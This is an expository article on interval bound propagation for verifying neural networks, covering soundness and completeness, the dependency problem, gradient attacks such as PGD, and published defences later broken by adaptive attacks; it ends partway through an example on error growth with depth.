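# Soundness and incompleteness of interval-based verification of neural networks

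## What does an interval verifier compute?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given region. The verifiers that need the least computation use interval analysis, which is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP) in machine-learning papers. They start with lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the input, compute bounds for every unit in the first layer, use those to bound the second layer, and continue until they have a range for each output.

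An interval verifier computes a range that contains every output the network can produce on the input region. The range usually also contains values the network never produces there, and these cause most of the method's difficulties. If the whole range satisfies the requirement, the verifier has a proof. If part of the range violates it, the verifier can't tell whether the network does, because the network may never produce the violating values.

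### The network and the requirement

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map Wz + b to its input vector z, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, and then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. The nonlinear function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer normally has no ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a score for each class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

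Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a requirement as a pair of sets X and Y, where every input in X must produce an output in Y. The most studied requirement is robustness. For a picture x₀ that the network classifies correctly, X contains every picture in which each pixel is within ε of its value in x₀, and Y contains every score vector in which the correct class scores highest. This X is a box, meaning that each coordinate ranges over its own interval independently of the others.

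Requirements can also concern inputs other than images. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives one for a network that steers an aircraft clear of other traffic. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. If an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Here too, each input ranges over its own interval, and the requirement is an inequality on one output.

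To prove that the correct class keeps the highest score among ten classes, the verifier has to show that the correct score minus each of the nine others is positive. Subtraction is an affine operation, so Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a final affine layer to the network to compute these differences. The verifier then needs only a lower bound above zero on each difference.

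### The interval rules

Trying the inputs one at a time cannot settle the matter. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and even if each pixel could take only three values, the region would hold 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, a number with 375 digits. Interval analysis does its arithmetic on whole ranges instead. Suppose a lies in [l, u] and b lies in [l′, u′]. Then:

- a + b lies in [l + l′, u + u′].
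- k·a lies in [k·l, k·u] if k is a positive constant.
- k·a lies in [k·u, k·l] if k is a negative constant, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.
- ReLU(a) lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], because ReLU never decreases.

Each of these rules takes one line to check. For addition, l ≤ a and l′ ≤ b give l + l′ ≤ a + b, and the upper bounds work the same way. Subtracting b means multiplying it by −1 and then adding, so a − b lies in [l − u′, u − l′], where the lower bound uses the *upper* bound of b. The ReLU rule also holds for any function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid or tanh.

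An affine layer consists of multiplications by constants followed by additions, so the rules above already cover it. There is a neater form for computers, though. Describe a box by its centre c (the midpoint of each interval) and its radius r (half the width of each interval). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, compute the new box as

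new centre = Wc + b
new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer as any ordinary input would. For the radius, think of a unit with a weight of −3 on an input that can move by 1 in either direction. The unit can then move by 3 in either direction, and the sign of the weight makes no difference. In the worst case all the inputs push the same way, so their contributions add up.

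A toy classifier for two-pixel pictures illustrates the procedure. Its scores are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for "left" and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for "right", so it chooses the side with the brighter pixel. It labels the picture x₀ = (0.6, 0.2) "left". For ε = 0.1, the input box has centre (0.6, 0.2) and radius (0.1, 0.1). After the affine step, the centre is (0.4, −0.4) and the radius is (0.2, 0.2), which gives the intervals [0.2, 0.6] and [−0.6, −0.2]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and maps the second to 0. The "left" score is therefore at least 0.2 and the "right" score is exactly 0, which proves that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters the label. The same calculation succeeds for every ε below 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the two pixels can become equally bright and the requirement fails, so no method could do better than intervals on this network.

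The affine step takes one multiplication by W and one by |W|, whereas tracking endpoints directly would take four matrix multiplications. Switching back to endpoints makes the ReLU step easier. Matrix multiplications account for most of the computation in running a network, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole analysis takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs. Exact verifiers may have to check an enormous number of cases one after another. The main reasons for using intervals are this saving in computation and the discovery that training can produce networks on which the bounds are tight.

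The rules remain sound when a verifier chains them through many layers. The range for the first layer contains every value that the layer can produce. The second layer's rule therefore receives a box that includes every vector the layer could receive, and returns a range that contains every result. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) states this as a proposition for ReLU networks of any shape. The argument does not depend on how well the network performs or how it was trained.

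The last step, comparing the scores, can be done more or less precisely. Suppose one score is h + 1 and the other is h, where h is a hidden unit that lies in [0, 2]. Bounding the scores separately puts the first in [1, 3] and the second in [0, 2]. The ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot rank the scores, although the first always exceeds the second by exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction before computing any bounds. In the example, h then cancels and the difference is 1. They prove that the merged bound is never looser than the separate one, and it adds almost no computation.

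Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with ranges of numbers in 1931, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) turned such rules into a general method for controlling errors in computer calculations. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a theory of how to analyse a program by running it on a simplified description of a set of inputs instead of a single input. Intervals are among the simplest such descriptions. Albarghouthi dates the first applications to neural networks to 2018, in papers by Gehr, Gowal, Wang and their colleagues. According to *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), the system that Gehr's group built, AI², could work with boxes or with more flexible shapes (zonotopes and polyhedra). The 2018 date may be a little late, since Gowal and colleagues trace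 their method to interval arithmetic in earlier verifiers built around logic solvers.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider the network

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The network has one input, two hidden units and one output. When x is positive, the first hidden unit equals x and the second is 0. When x is negative, the first is 0 and the second equals −x. Either way the two add up to |x|, so y = 1.5 − |x|. The true output range is therefore [0.5, 1.5], with the maximum at x = 0 and the minimum at x = −1 and x = 1.

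The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x, so each hidden unit lies in [0, 1] after ReLU. The output layer has weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1.5. The box of hidden values has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5), so the output has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Interval analysis therefore returns [−0.5, 1.5].

The upper bound is exact. The lower bound is too low by 1, because it allows for both hidden units reaching 1 together, which no single x can bring about. What that error costs depends on the question:

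| Requirement | Is it true? | What the bounds establish | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > −1 | Yes | y is at least −0.5, which is above −1 | proved |
| y > 0 | Yes, y never falls below 0.5 | y is at least −0.5, which is not enough | unknown |
| y > 1 | No, y = 0.5 at x = 1 | y is between −0.5 and 1.5, which leaves it open | unknown |

The first requirement holds by a wide enough margin that the loose bound doesn't matter. The verifier gives the other two the same verdict, although one is true and the other false, because it has only the interval [−0.5, 1.5], which contains both 0 and 1. The amount by which the bound falls short doesn't show whether a requirement is true either. The network y = x + 0.5 has the same interval bounds on the same inputs. For that network the bounds are exact, and y > 0 is false at x = −1, whereas the original network satisfies y > 0 on all of these inputs.

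Intervals alone can refute a requirement only when the bounds show that every input in the region violates it. In the original network, for example, the upper bound on y is 1.5, so every input in the region is a counterexample to y > 2, meaning an input for which the network violates the requirement. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, include this case in their description of interval arithmetic: a lower bound on the right side of the threshold proves the requirement, an upper bound on the wrong side disproves it, and anything else is inconclusive. An interval verifier can't disprove robustness, because the region surrounds a picture that the network classifies correctly, and a correct upper bound can't rule out an input that meets the requirement. Its only verdicts on robustness are proved and unknown. To show that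 y > 1 fails, someone has to run the network on an actual input, such as x = 1.

### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as proved. Szász and colleagues define the terms this way and allow a verifier to output true, false or unknown. It outputs unknown when it has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

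Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never reports a proof, and a program that always answers "proved" is complete. Interval analysis is sound, at least for exact arithmetic on real numbers and if the programmer has implemented every rule correctly, so it cannot certify a false property. It is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true one, and the requirement y > 0 is enough to show this.

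"Sound" also applies to a single rule. Albarghouthi calls a rule for a function sound if, for every input interval, the interval it returns contains every value the function takes there. A verifier built from sound rules is sound, by the layer-by-layer argument above. A rule can be sound however loose its intervals are. For inputs in [−1, 1], a ReLU rule that returned [−1000, 1000] would be useless, but it would never lead to a false proof. A rule that returned [0, 0.99] would be much tighter but unsound, because it excludes ReLU(1) = 1.

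Other authors define soundness and completeness somewhat differently, which can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues define soundness as above, but they call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. They include the second condition because some solvers in their survey return "violated" whenever the computed range extends outside the permitted set. In the example above, such a solver using intervals would report the property y > 0 as violated. By their definitions, the solver is sound but incomplete, and its "violated" means no more than "unknown".

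Boetius and colleagues would call the same solver unsound, because they require a sound verifier to produce both only valid proofs and only genuine counterexamples. They call a verifier complete if it delivers a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A verifier that proves every true property and answers "unknown" to every false one is therefore complete under Szász and colleagues' definition but incomplete under those of the other two groups.

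Some definitions have no third verdict. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey that borrows its wording from program analysis, a verifier either accepts or rejects. It is sound if it never accepts when the undesired event can happen, and complete if it never rejects when the event cannot happen. Under these definitions, "unknown" has to count as a rejection. *FAME* (2026) explains soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives", where a positive is a certificate. It attributes the "don't know" state to bounds that are too loose to prove a true property. Like logic solvers, it labels a query SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

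## How does a proof differ from a failure to find a counterexample?

Suppose an interval verifier reports that it has proved a requirement, and another program searches the same region for a counterexample and finds none. Both results support the claim that the network meets the requirement, but only the proof rules out a counterexample among the untested inputs.

### Why sound rules add up to a proof

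Written out in full, the layer-by-layer argument for soundness is an induction. Let B₀ be the input box, and let B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ be the boxes that the verifier computes for the layers in turn. Take any input x in B₀ and run the network on it. Write z₀ for x itself, z₁ for the vector that the first layer produces, and so on up to the output zₙ. Then zᵢ lies in Bᵢ for every i:

- **Start.** z₀ is x, which lies in B₀.
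- **Step.** Suppose zᵢ lies in Bᵢ. The rule for the next layer is sound, so Bᵢ₊₁ contains whatever that layer produces from any vector in Bᵢ. Since zᵢ is one of those vectors, Bᵢ₊₁ contains zᵢ₊₁.

After n steps, zₙ lies in Bₙ. The argument holds for any x in the region, so Bₙ contains the output for every input there. For example, in the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the input x = 0.3 gives the hidden values 0.3 and 0, which lie in their intervals [0, 1], and the output 1.2, which lies in [−0.5, 1.5].

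The induction works however loose the boxes are. But if a rule leaves out even one value the layer can actually produce, the induction fails at that layer, and precise rules in later layers can't repair it.

The argument also works for networks that aren't a simple chain of layers. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) build networks from five kinds of expression: a constant, an input, the sum of two networks, a constant times a network, and an activation function applied to a network. These are enough for convolutional networks and other architectures without loops. The induction then runs over expressions instead of layers. For example, if the intervals for two expressions contain their real values, the addition rule gives an interval that contains the real value of their sum.

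### Verification as refutation

The same calculation can serve as a proof by contradiction. We assume that some input in the region breaks the requirement and derive what else would have to be true of that input. If the consequences contradict one another, no such input exists, and the requirement holds.

Suppose the network above must satisfy y > −1 for every x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range that gives y ≤ −1. The interval rules show that y ≥ −0.5 for every x in the range, so no counterexample exists and the requirement is proved.

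Now suppose we want to prove that y > 0. We assume that some x gives y ≤ 0, and the interval rules again give −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.5. Together, these bounds place y between −0.5 and 0, which is consistent, so the refutation fails. No counterexample exists, but the intervals can't rule one out because they leave out a connection between the two hidden units.

Therefore, if the verifier finds no contradiction, a counterexample may exist, as for y > 1, or the verifier may have discarded the fact that would have ruled one out, as for y > 0.

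Some verifiers are exact. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, combines the network and the negated requirement in a single formula. As Albarghouthi describes it, the solver can split any ReLU into two cases. Either the input is at least 0 and passes through unchanged, or the input is at most 0 and the output is 0. Every real input falls under at least one case, so if both lead to a contradiction, the requirement holds. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, the remaining constraints are linear. If they contain no contradiction, their solution is a genuine counterexample, so the requirement is false. However, n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

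### How an attack works

An attack is a heuristic search for a counterexample. Most attacks on image classifiers follow gradients, and the best known is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it both to test networks and to train them. PGD needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the loss. The attack then proceeds as follows:

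1. Pick a random starting point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left its permitted interval, put it back at the nearer end.
5. Run the network on the new picture. If it breaks the requirement, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds start again from another random point.

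In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, and Π is the "projection" back into the region. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step from the original picture. PGD's smaller steps let it change direction as the gradient changes.

Suppose we run PGD on the false requirement y > 1, with −y as the loss and a step of 0.25. From x = 0.2, the first step leads to x = 0.45, where y = 1.05. The second leads to x = 0.7, where y = 0.8, which is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on x = 0.7, without having to trust the attack.

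If the attack starts from x = 0 instead, the slopes of the two hidden units cancel, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. It finds no counterexample, although half of the region (every x at least 0.5 away from zero) consists of them. A random start would almost certainly avoid this point, but a large network can have many places where a search gets stuck, and they are much harder to spot.

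On the true requirement y > 0, the attack runs to one end of the region and finds nothing lower than y = 0.5. This time there is no counterexample to find, but the failure looks just like the one from x = 0. The attack shows that the minimum of y is *at most* 0.5, and interval analysis shows that it is *at least* −0.5. Zero lies between these bounds, so even together they don't settle whether the requirement holds.

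On a test set, the share of images for which the network is robust is at least the share with a proof and at most the share on which an attack fails.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD is hard to beat. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The loss soon levelled off, and the final values clustered closely with no outliers, even though the attack had ended at widely separated points. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

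Later descriptions sometimes overstate this work. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". Their experiments don't support a claim that strong. Even 100,000 starting points are a tiny sample of a region with hundreds of dimensions, and the conjecture concerns only what gradient-based attacks can find.

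### Why "no counterexample found" is complete but unsound

Suppose a program runs PGD and reports "proved" whenever the attack finds nothing. Szász and colleagues point out that this program is complete, because a true property has no counterexample to find, so the program always reports it as proved. They add that the attack has to run the network exactly as its users run it. A copy that rounds differently might violate the property on an input that the real network handles correctly.

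The program is unsound, however, because it also reports "proved" when the attack misses an existing counterexample. For example, it would certify y > 1 if the attack started at x = 0.

Reporting "unknown" instead of "proved" when the program finds no counterexample makes it sound and does not affect the counterexamples it does find. An attack that reports results this way can sensibly be paired with a verifier. In the example, intervals prove y > −1, the attack refutes y > 1, and only y > 0 remains unknown. Attacks and verifiers can also be used to check each other. For example, a verifier is unsound if it reports a proof for a network with a planted counterexample.

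### Defences that fell to better attacks

Research on defences against attacks gives fairly clear evidence that attacks miss counterexamples often enough to matter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the methods relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though counterexamples still exist. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

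This can happen in our example if a defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. The output then changes in jumps, and the slope between jumps is zero. PGD started at x = 0.2 therefore stays there, even though x = 0.7 still breaks the requirement y > 1. One of the new attacks keeps the rounding when running the network but leaves it out when computing the gradient. The search then moves to 0.45 and 0.7 as before.

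Interval analysis would not have needed this repair. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both endpoints is sound. Here, rounding leaves the interval [−1, 1] and the output range [−0.5, 1.5] unchanged. It can stop a gradient search, but it can't produce a false proof of y > 1, because the interval rules don't use gradients.

One of the defeated methods, thermometer encoding, works much like this rounding. It turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in this encoding with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, so that a gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. One of these, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's units. Averaging the gradient over ten runs brought its accuracy on CIFAR-10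 down to 0%. PixelDefend cleans up each picture with a second model before classifying it, and that computation is so long that the gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

The accuracies on attacked pictures fell a long way:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
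| Input transformations, strongest version | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The paper on random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The new attack partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, where it worked on 45% of pictures.

Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the robustness claims of the other two papers, which both relied on adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the resulting pictures correctly. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. This is real evidence of robustness, because the attackers were capable and had just defeated seven other methods, but 47% is still only an upper limit on the network's robustness. The study left out two ICLR papers that did offer proofs, so its results don't apply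 to them.

Evaluators responded by making their attacks *adaptive*. An adaptive attack is one that its designers build after the defence is final, using everything they know about it. Athalye and colleagues asked for at least an attempt at one with every new defence. They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has it.
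- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where gradient attacks don't.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Adaptive attacks soon became the standard way to test defences, but they still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to a particular defence.

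According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers had started treating the absence of the five warning signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was free of obfuscated gradients. Some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the signs, a possibility that Athalye and colleagues had allowed for in the original paper. Researchers who treat a clean checklist as conclusive repeat the mistake it was meant to catch, because they take a failure to find something as proof that it isn't there.

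### The four combinations

A method can be sound, complete, both or neither. Methods other than attacks may also be complete without being sound. For example, Liu and colleagues describe the original version of DLV, a program that searches a network's hidden layers for counterexamples, as complete but sound only under an assumption about its search tree.

An interval verifier with the unsound ReLU rule that turns [−1, 1] into [0, 0.99] is neither sound nor complete. It would certify some false properties, and on the original example it would fail to prove the true requirement y > 0 because its lower bound for y would be −0.48.

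| Sound? | Complete? | Method | Verdict on a true property | Verdict on a false property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reluplex, in exact arithmetic | proved | counterexample |
| Yes | No | Interval analysis | proved or unknown | never proved |
| No | Yes | PGD that reports "proved" when it finds nothing | proved | counterexample or a false "proved" |
| No | No | Interval analysis with the faulty ReLU rule | proved or unknown | sometimes a false "proved" |

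## How do separate bounds for each layer hide a contradiction?

Interval analysis can't prove that y > 0 for the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), although the requirement is true and every rule in the calculation is sound. The reason is easiest to see in the simpler expression x − x.

### The dependency problem

Suppose x lies in [0, 1]. The subtraction rule bounds x − x by [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], yet x − x is 0 for every x.

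The rule is correct. If a and b are unrelated numbers in [0, 1], then a − b can be anything from −1 to 1, and the rule has to allow for that. Its only inputs are the two intervals, which are the same whether a and b are unrelated or always equal.

Numerical analysts call this the *dependency problem*. According to *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022), it arises when an expression contains the same interval variable more than once. The interval for x − x is twice as wide as the interval for x, so the error shrinks as the interval for x narrows, but it vanishes only when x is a single point.

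Interval bounds can stay exact when a variable is repeated. On [0, 1], the addition rule gives the exact range [0, 2] for x + x, because both copies of x are largest at x = 1 and smallest at x = 0. The bounds become loose when the copies push the result in opposite directions, and simplifying the expression first can then tighten them considerably. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) gives the example of adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. Bounding the two expressions separately and adding the results gives [−5, 9]. Cancelling x and y first leaves 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3].

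In a fully connected layer, every unit uses every value from the layer before, so each value occurs as many times as the layer has units. The ReLUs usually make it impossible to cancel these repetitions algebraically. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) illustrated the problem on a network of only five units. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that the problem is worse in deep networks, because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous one.

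### Two maxima that no input shares

In the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the variable x occurs twice, with opposite signs. The lower bound of −0.5 on y requires both hidden units to reach their upper bound of 1:

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| none | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both upper bounds on the hidden units are correct and attainable, but ReLU(x) = 1 requires x = 1, whereas ReLU(−x) = 1 requires x = −1. The box of hidden values doesn't record which input produced which bound, so the output layer combines the value from x = 1 with the value from x = −1. The upper bound of 1.5 on y is still exact because it requires both hidden units to be 0, which happens at x = 0.

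The two hidden values, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can be plotted as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. As x moves from −1 to 1, the point traces an L, down the vertical axis from (0, 1) to the origin and then along the horizontal axis to (1, 0). Interval analysis replaces the L with the whole square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The requirement y > 0 fails only in a small triangle in the top right corner of the square, where the coordinates add up to 1.5 or more. The L lies outside this triangle because the coordinates of its points add up to at most 1.

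The loss of precision depends on the region as well as the network. For x between −ε and ε, where ε is at most 1.5, the true minimum of y is 1.5 − ε, but the interval bound is 1.5 − 2ε. The requirement y > 0 holds for every ε below 1.5, but interval bounds prove it only for ε below 0.75. The bounds are exact if the region lies entirely on one side of zero. For example, if x is between 0.1 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0.

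The effect can also occur without ReLUs. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) gives an example with two values, a in [1, 3] and b in [2, 4]. One unit computes 2a + b, which lies in [4, 10], and another computes a + 2b, which lies in [5, 11]. If the next layer subtracts a + 2b from 2a + b, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 10 − 5 = 5. Reaching that bound would require a = 3 and b = 4 in the first unit but a = 1 and b = 2 in the second. The difference equals a − b, which can't exceed 1.

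### What the next layer receives

Interval analysis finds a unit's upper bound by maximizing the unit over the incoming box. For an affine unit, the maximum occurs at the upper end of each interval with a positive weight and the lower end of each interval with a negative weight. A second unit with different signs in its weights reaches its maximum at a different point. The verifier passes both maxima to the next layer and discards the points where they occur.

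The resulting error has a simple form when the bounds on the hidden units are exact, as they are in the example. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of hidden units h₁, …, hₙ with weights c₁, …, cₙ. Then

true minimum = min over x of [c₁h₁(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x)]
interval bound = [min over x of c₁h₁(x)] + … + [min over x of cₙhₙ(x)]

The true minimum uses the same x in every term. The interval bound minimises each term separately, allowing a different x for each, so it is never higher than the true minimum. The two are equal exactly when some input minimises every term at once. In a deeper network, each layer's bound is computed in the same way, but over a box that may already contain points that no input produces.

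Interval verification discards so much information because a box for n units takes only 2n numbers, while the exact set of reachable values can be far more complicated. Suppose a layer computes both ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each of 20 inputs. The box for its 40 units takes 80 numbers, but the exact reachable set has a separate piece for every combination of positive and negative inputs, which makes more than a million pieces.

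### The loss occurs when a value is copied

Mirman and colleagues break a ReLU network down into elementary operations, which makes it possible to say exactly where the information disappears. The operations include multiplying by a constant, applying ReLU, adding two numbers, and copying a number x to make the pair (x, x). The network from the example then becomes:

1. Copy x to get (x, x).
2. Multiply the second copy by −1.
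3. Apply ReLU to each.
4. Multiply each by −1, add them, and add 1.5.

Steps 2 to 4 lose no precision if they start from a box. Multiplication and ReLU turn an interval into exactly the interval of their results. Addition does too if the two numbers can vary independently, as they can by definition in a box.

Copying is different because the interval rule includes pairs that cannot occur. If x ranges over an interval B, the pairs (x, x) form the diagonal of the square B × B, but the rule returns the whole square. Albarghouthi calls intervals a *non-relational* domain because they bound each coordinate separately and cannot represent a relation between two of them, such as equality. From then on, the analysis treats the copies as two independent numbers with the same range.

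The error appears when the network combines copies of the same value. If a network outputs x and −x separately, the interval for each output is exact, and so is the check of a requirement that concerns only one of them. The bounds become too loose when a later unit adds the two. A network that never copies a value, in which each input and each unit feeds exactly one other unit, would therefore have exact interval bounds. It would also be very limited, since it could use each pixel of a picture only once.

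Mirman and colleagues illustrate the delay with a small network that is robust on three neighbouring input intervals, [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. After the second affine layer, the boxes for two of these intervals overlap, although the true values do not. At the output, interval analysis returns [−1, 1] for all three, so the bounds no longer distinguish the classes.

The same loss affects calculations of a network's slope. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) considers a network whose output is always 0, so its slope is also 0. At x = 0, the usual interval chain rule gives each ReLU slope the range [0, 1], then subtracts one range from the other to get [−1, 1].

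### The best box at every layer can still give a loose result

Better rules for each layer cannot fix the problem, because the boxes are already as small as possible. For an affine layer, interval analysis computes the smallest box that contains every result from the incoming box, since each bound is reached at some point in the incoming box. The ReLU step is exact. The square that replaces the diagonal after copying is also the smallest box that contains the diagonal.

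For the example network, the smallest box around the L-shaped set of hidden values is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The smallest interval that contains the output for every point of that square is [−0.5, 1.5]. Each layer's bounds are as tight as possible given the bounds on its inputs, but the smallest interval that contains all the network's actual outputs is [0.5, 1.5].

Abstract interpretation, which works with simplified descriptions of sets, has terms for this. The *best correct approximation* of a step takes all the points that the incoming description allows, applies the step to them exactly, and returns the tightest description of the results. For intervals, that description is a box. Write box(S) for the smallest box that contains a set S. A step f is *complete* for S if

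box(f(box(S))) = box(f(S))

On the left, the analysis encloses S in a box before applying f. On the right, it applies f to S itself. Completeness means that enclosing S first does not change the final box.

Completeness in this sense differs from completeness of a verifier, which means proving every true property, but the two are related. If each step is complete for the set of values that reaches it, the final box is the tightest possible. Interval analysis then proves every true requirement that only limits individual outputs.

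Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) explain in *Elusive but Coverable* that chaining best approximations guarantees a best approximation of the whole only if the later step is complete for the output of the earlier one. They call this *local* completeness because it concerns one particular set instead of all possible sets. In the example, applying the output layer to the L of hidden values gives [0.5, 1.5], but applying it to the square gives [−0.5, 1.5], so the output layer is not complete for the L. If x lies in [0, 1] instead, the hidden values form a single segment along the horizontal axis, which is already a box, so the same output layer is complete for that set.

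Giacobazzi and his co-authors developed the theory of completeness over about three decades. In this theory, whether a step is complete depends on the step and the kind of description, not on how the rule is written. Better rules can't help, because if the best correct approximation loses precision, every other sound rule for the same descriptions does too. *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* gives a small example in which the analysis keeps only the sign of each number. A negative number plus a positive one can have any sign, so the best available answer is "unknown", even when the numbers are −1 and 1 and the sum is 0. Squaring, however, is complete because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. According to *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), a best approximation always exists, but complete ones are uncommon.

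However, rewriting the network can change the answer. Carpenter and Giacobazzi stress that the precision of an analysis depends on how a program is written as well as on what it computes. If a single unit computed |x| directly, the network would compute the same function without copying x. The unit's interval would be [0, 1], and 1.5 − |x| would lie in [0.5, 1.5], which is exact.

They also prove that nearly every kind of description can lose precision. If the descriptions can't represent a set of inputs exactly, some program makes the analysis lose precision on that set, unless the analysis is so crude that it always returns "anything is possible". The proof picks a point that lies inside the description but outside the set, and builds a program that treats only this point differently. Their theorem concerns programs in general, but the same construction works with a ReLU on the L of hidden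 values. The unit ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) is 0 at every point of the L and 1 at the unreachable corner (1, 1), so interval analysis gives it the range [0, 1].

### Growth with depth

A single layer may add only a modest error, but the next layer takes the enlarged box as its starting point. To see how fast this can grow, consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees:

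u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2
v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

Its second layer rotates the plane back by 45 degrees, the third repeats the first, and so on for 20 layers. Each layer also adds a bias of 2,000 to both units, which the next layer subtracts before rotating. This keeps the inputs to the ReLUs positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. A final affine layer removes the last bias. The rotations cancel in pairs, and the network returns its input unchanged.

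Interval analysis computes the radius of each new box from the absolute values of the weights, which are all 1/√2. If both coordinates have radius r, the new radius is r/√2 + r/√2 = √2 · r. The box therefore becomes wider by a factor of √2 at every layer, whichever way the layer rotates. Leaving out the biases, the largest value of each coordinate is:

| Layers | True maximum | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
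| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

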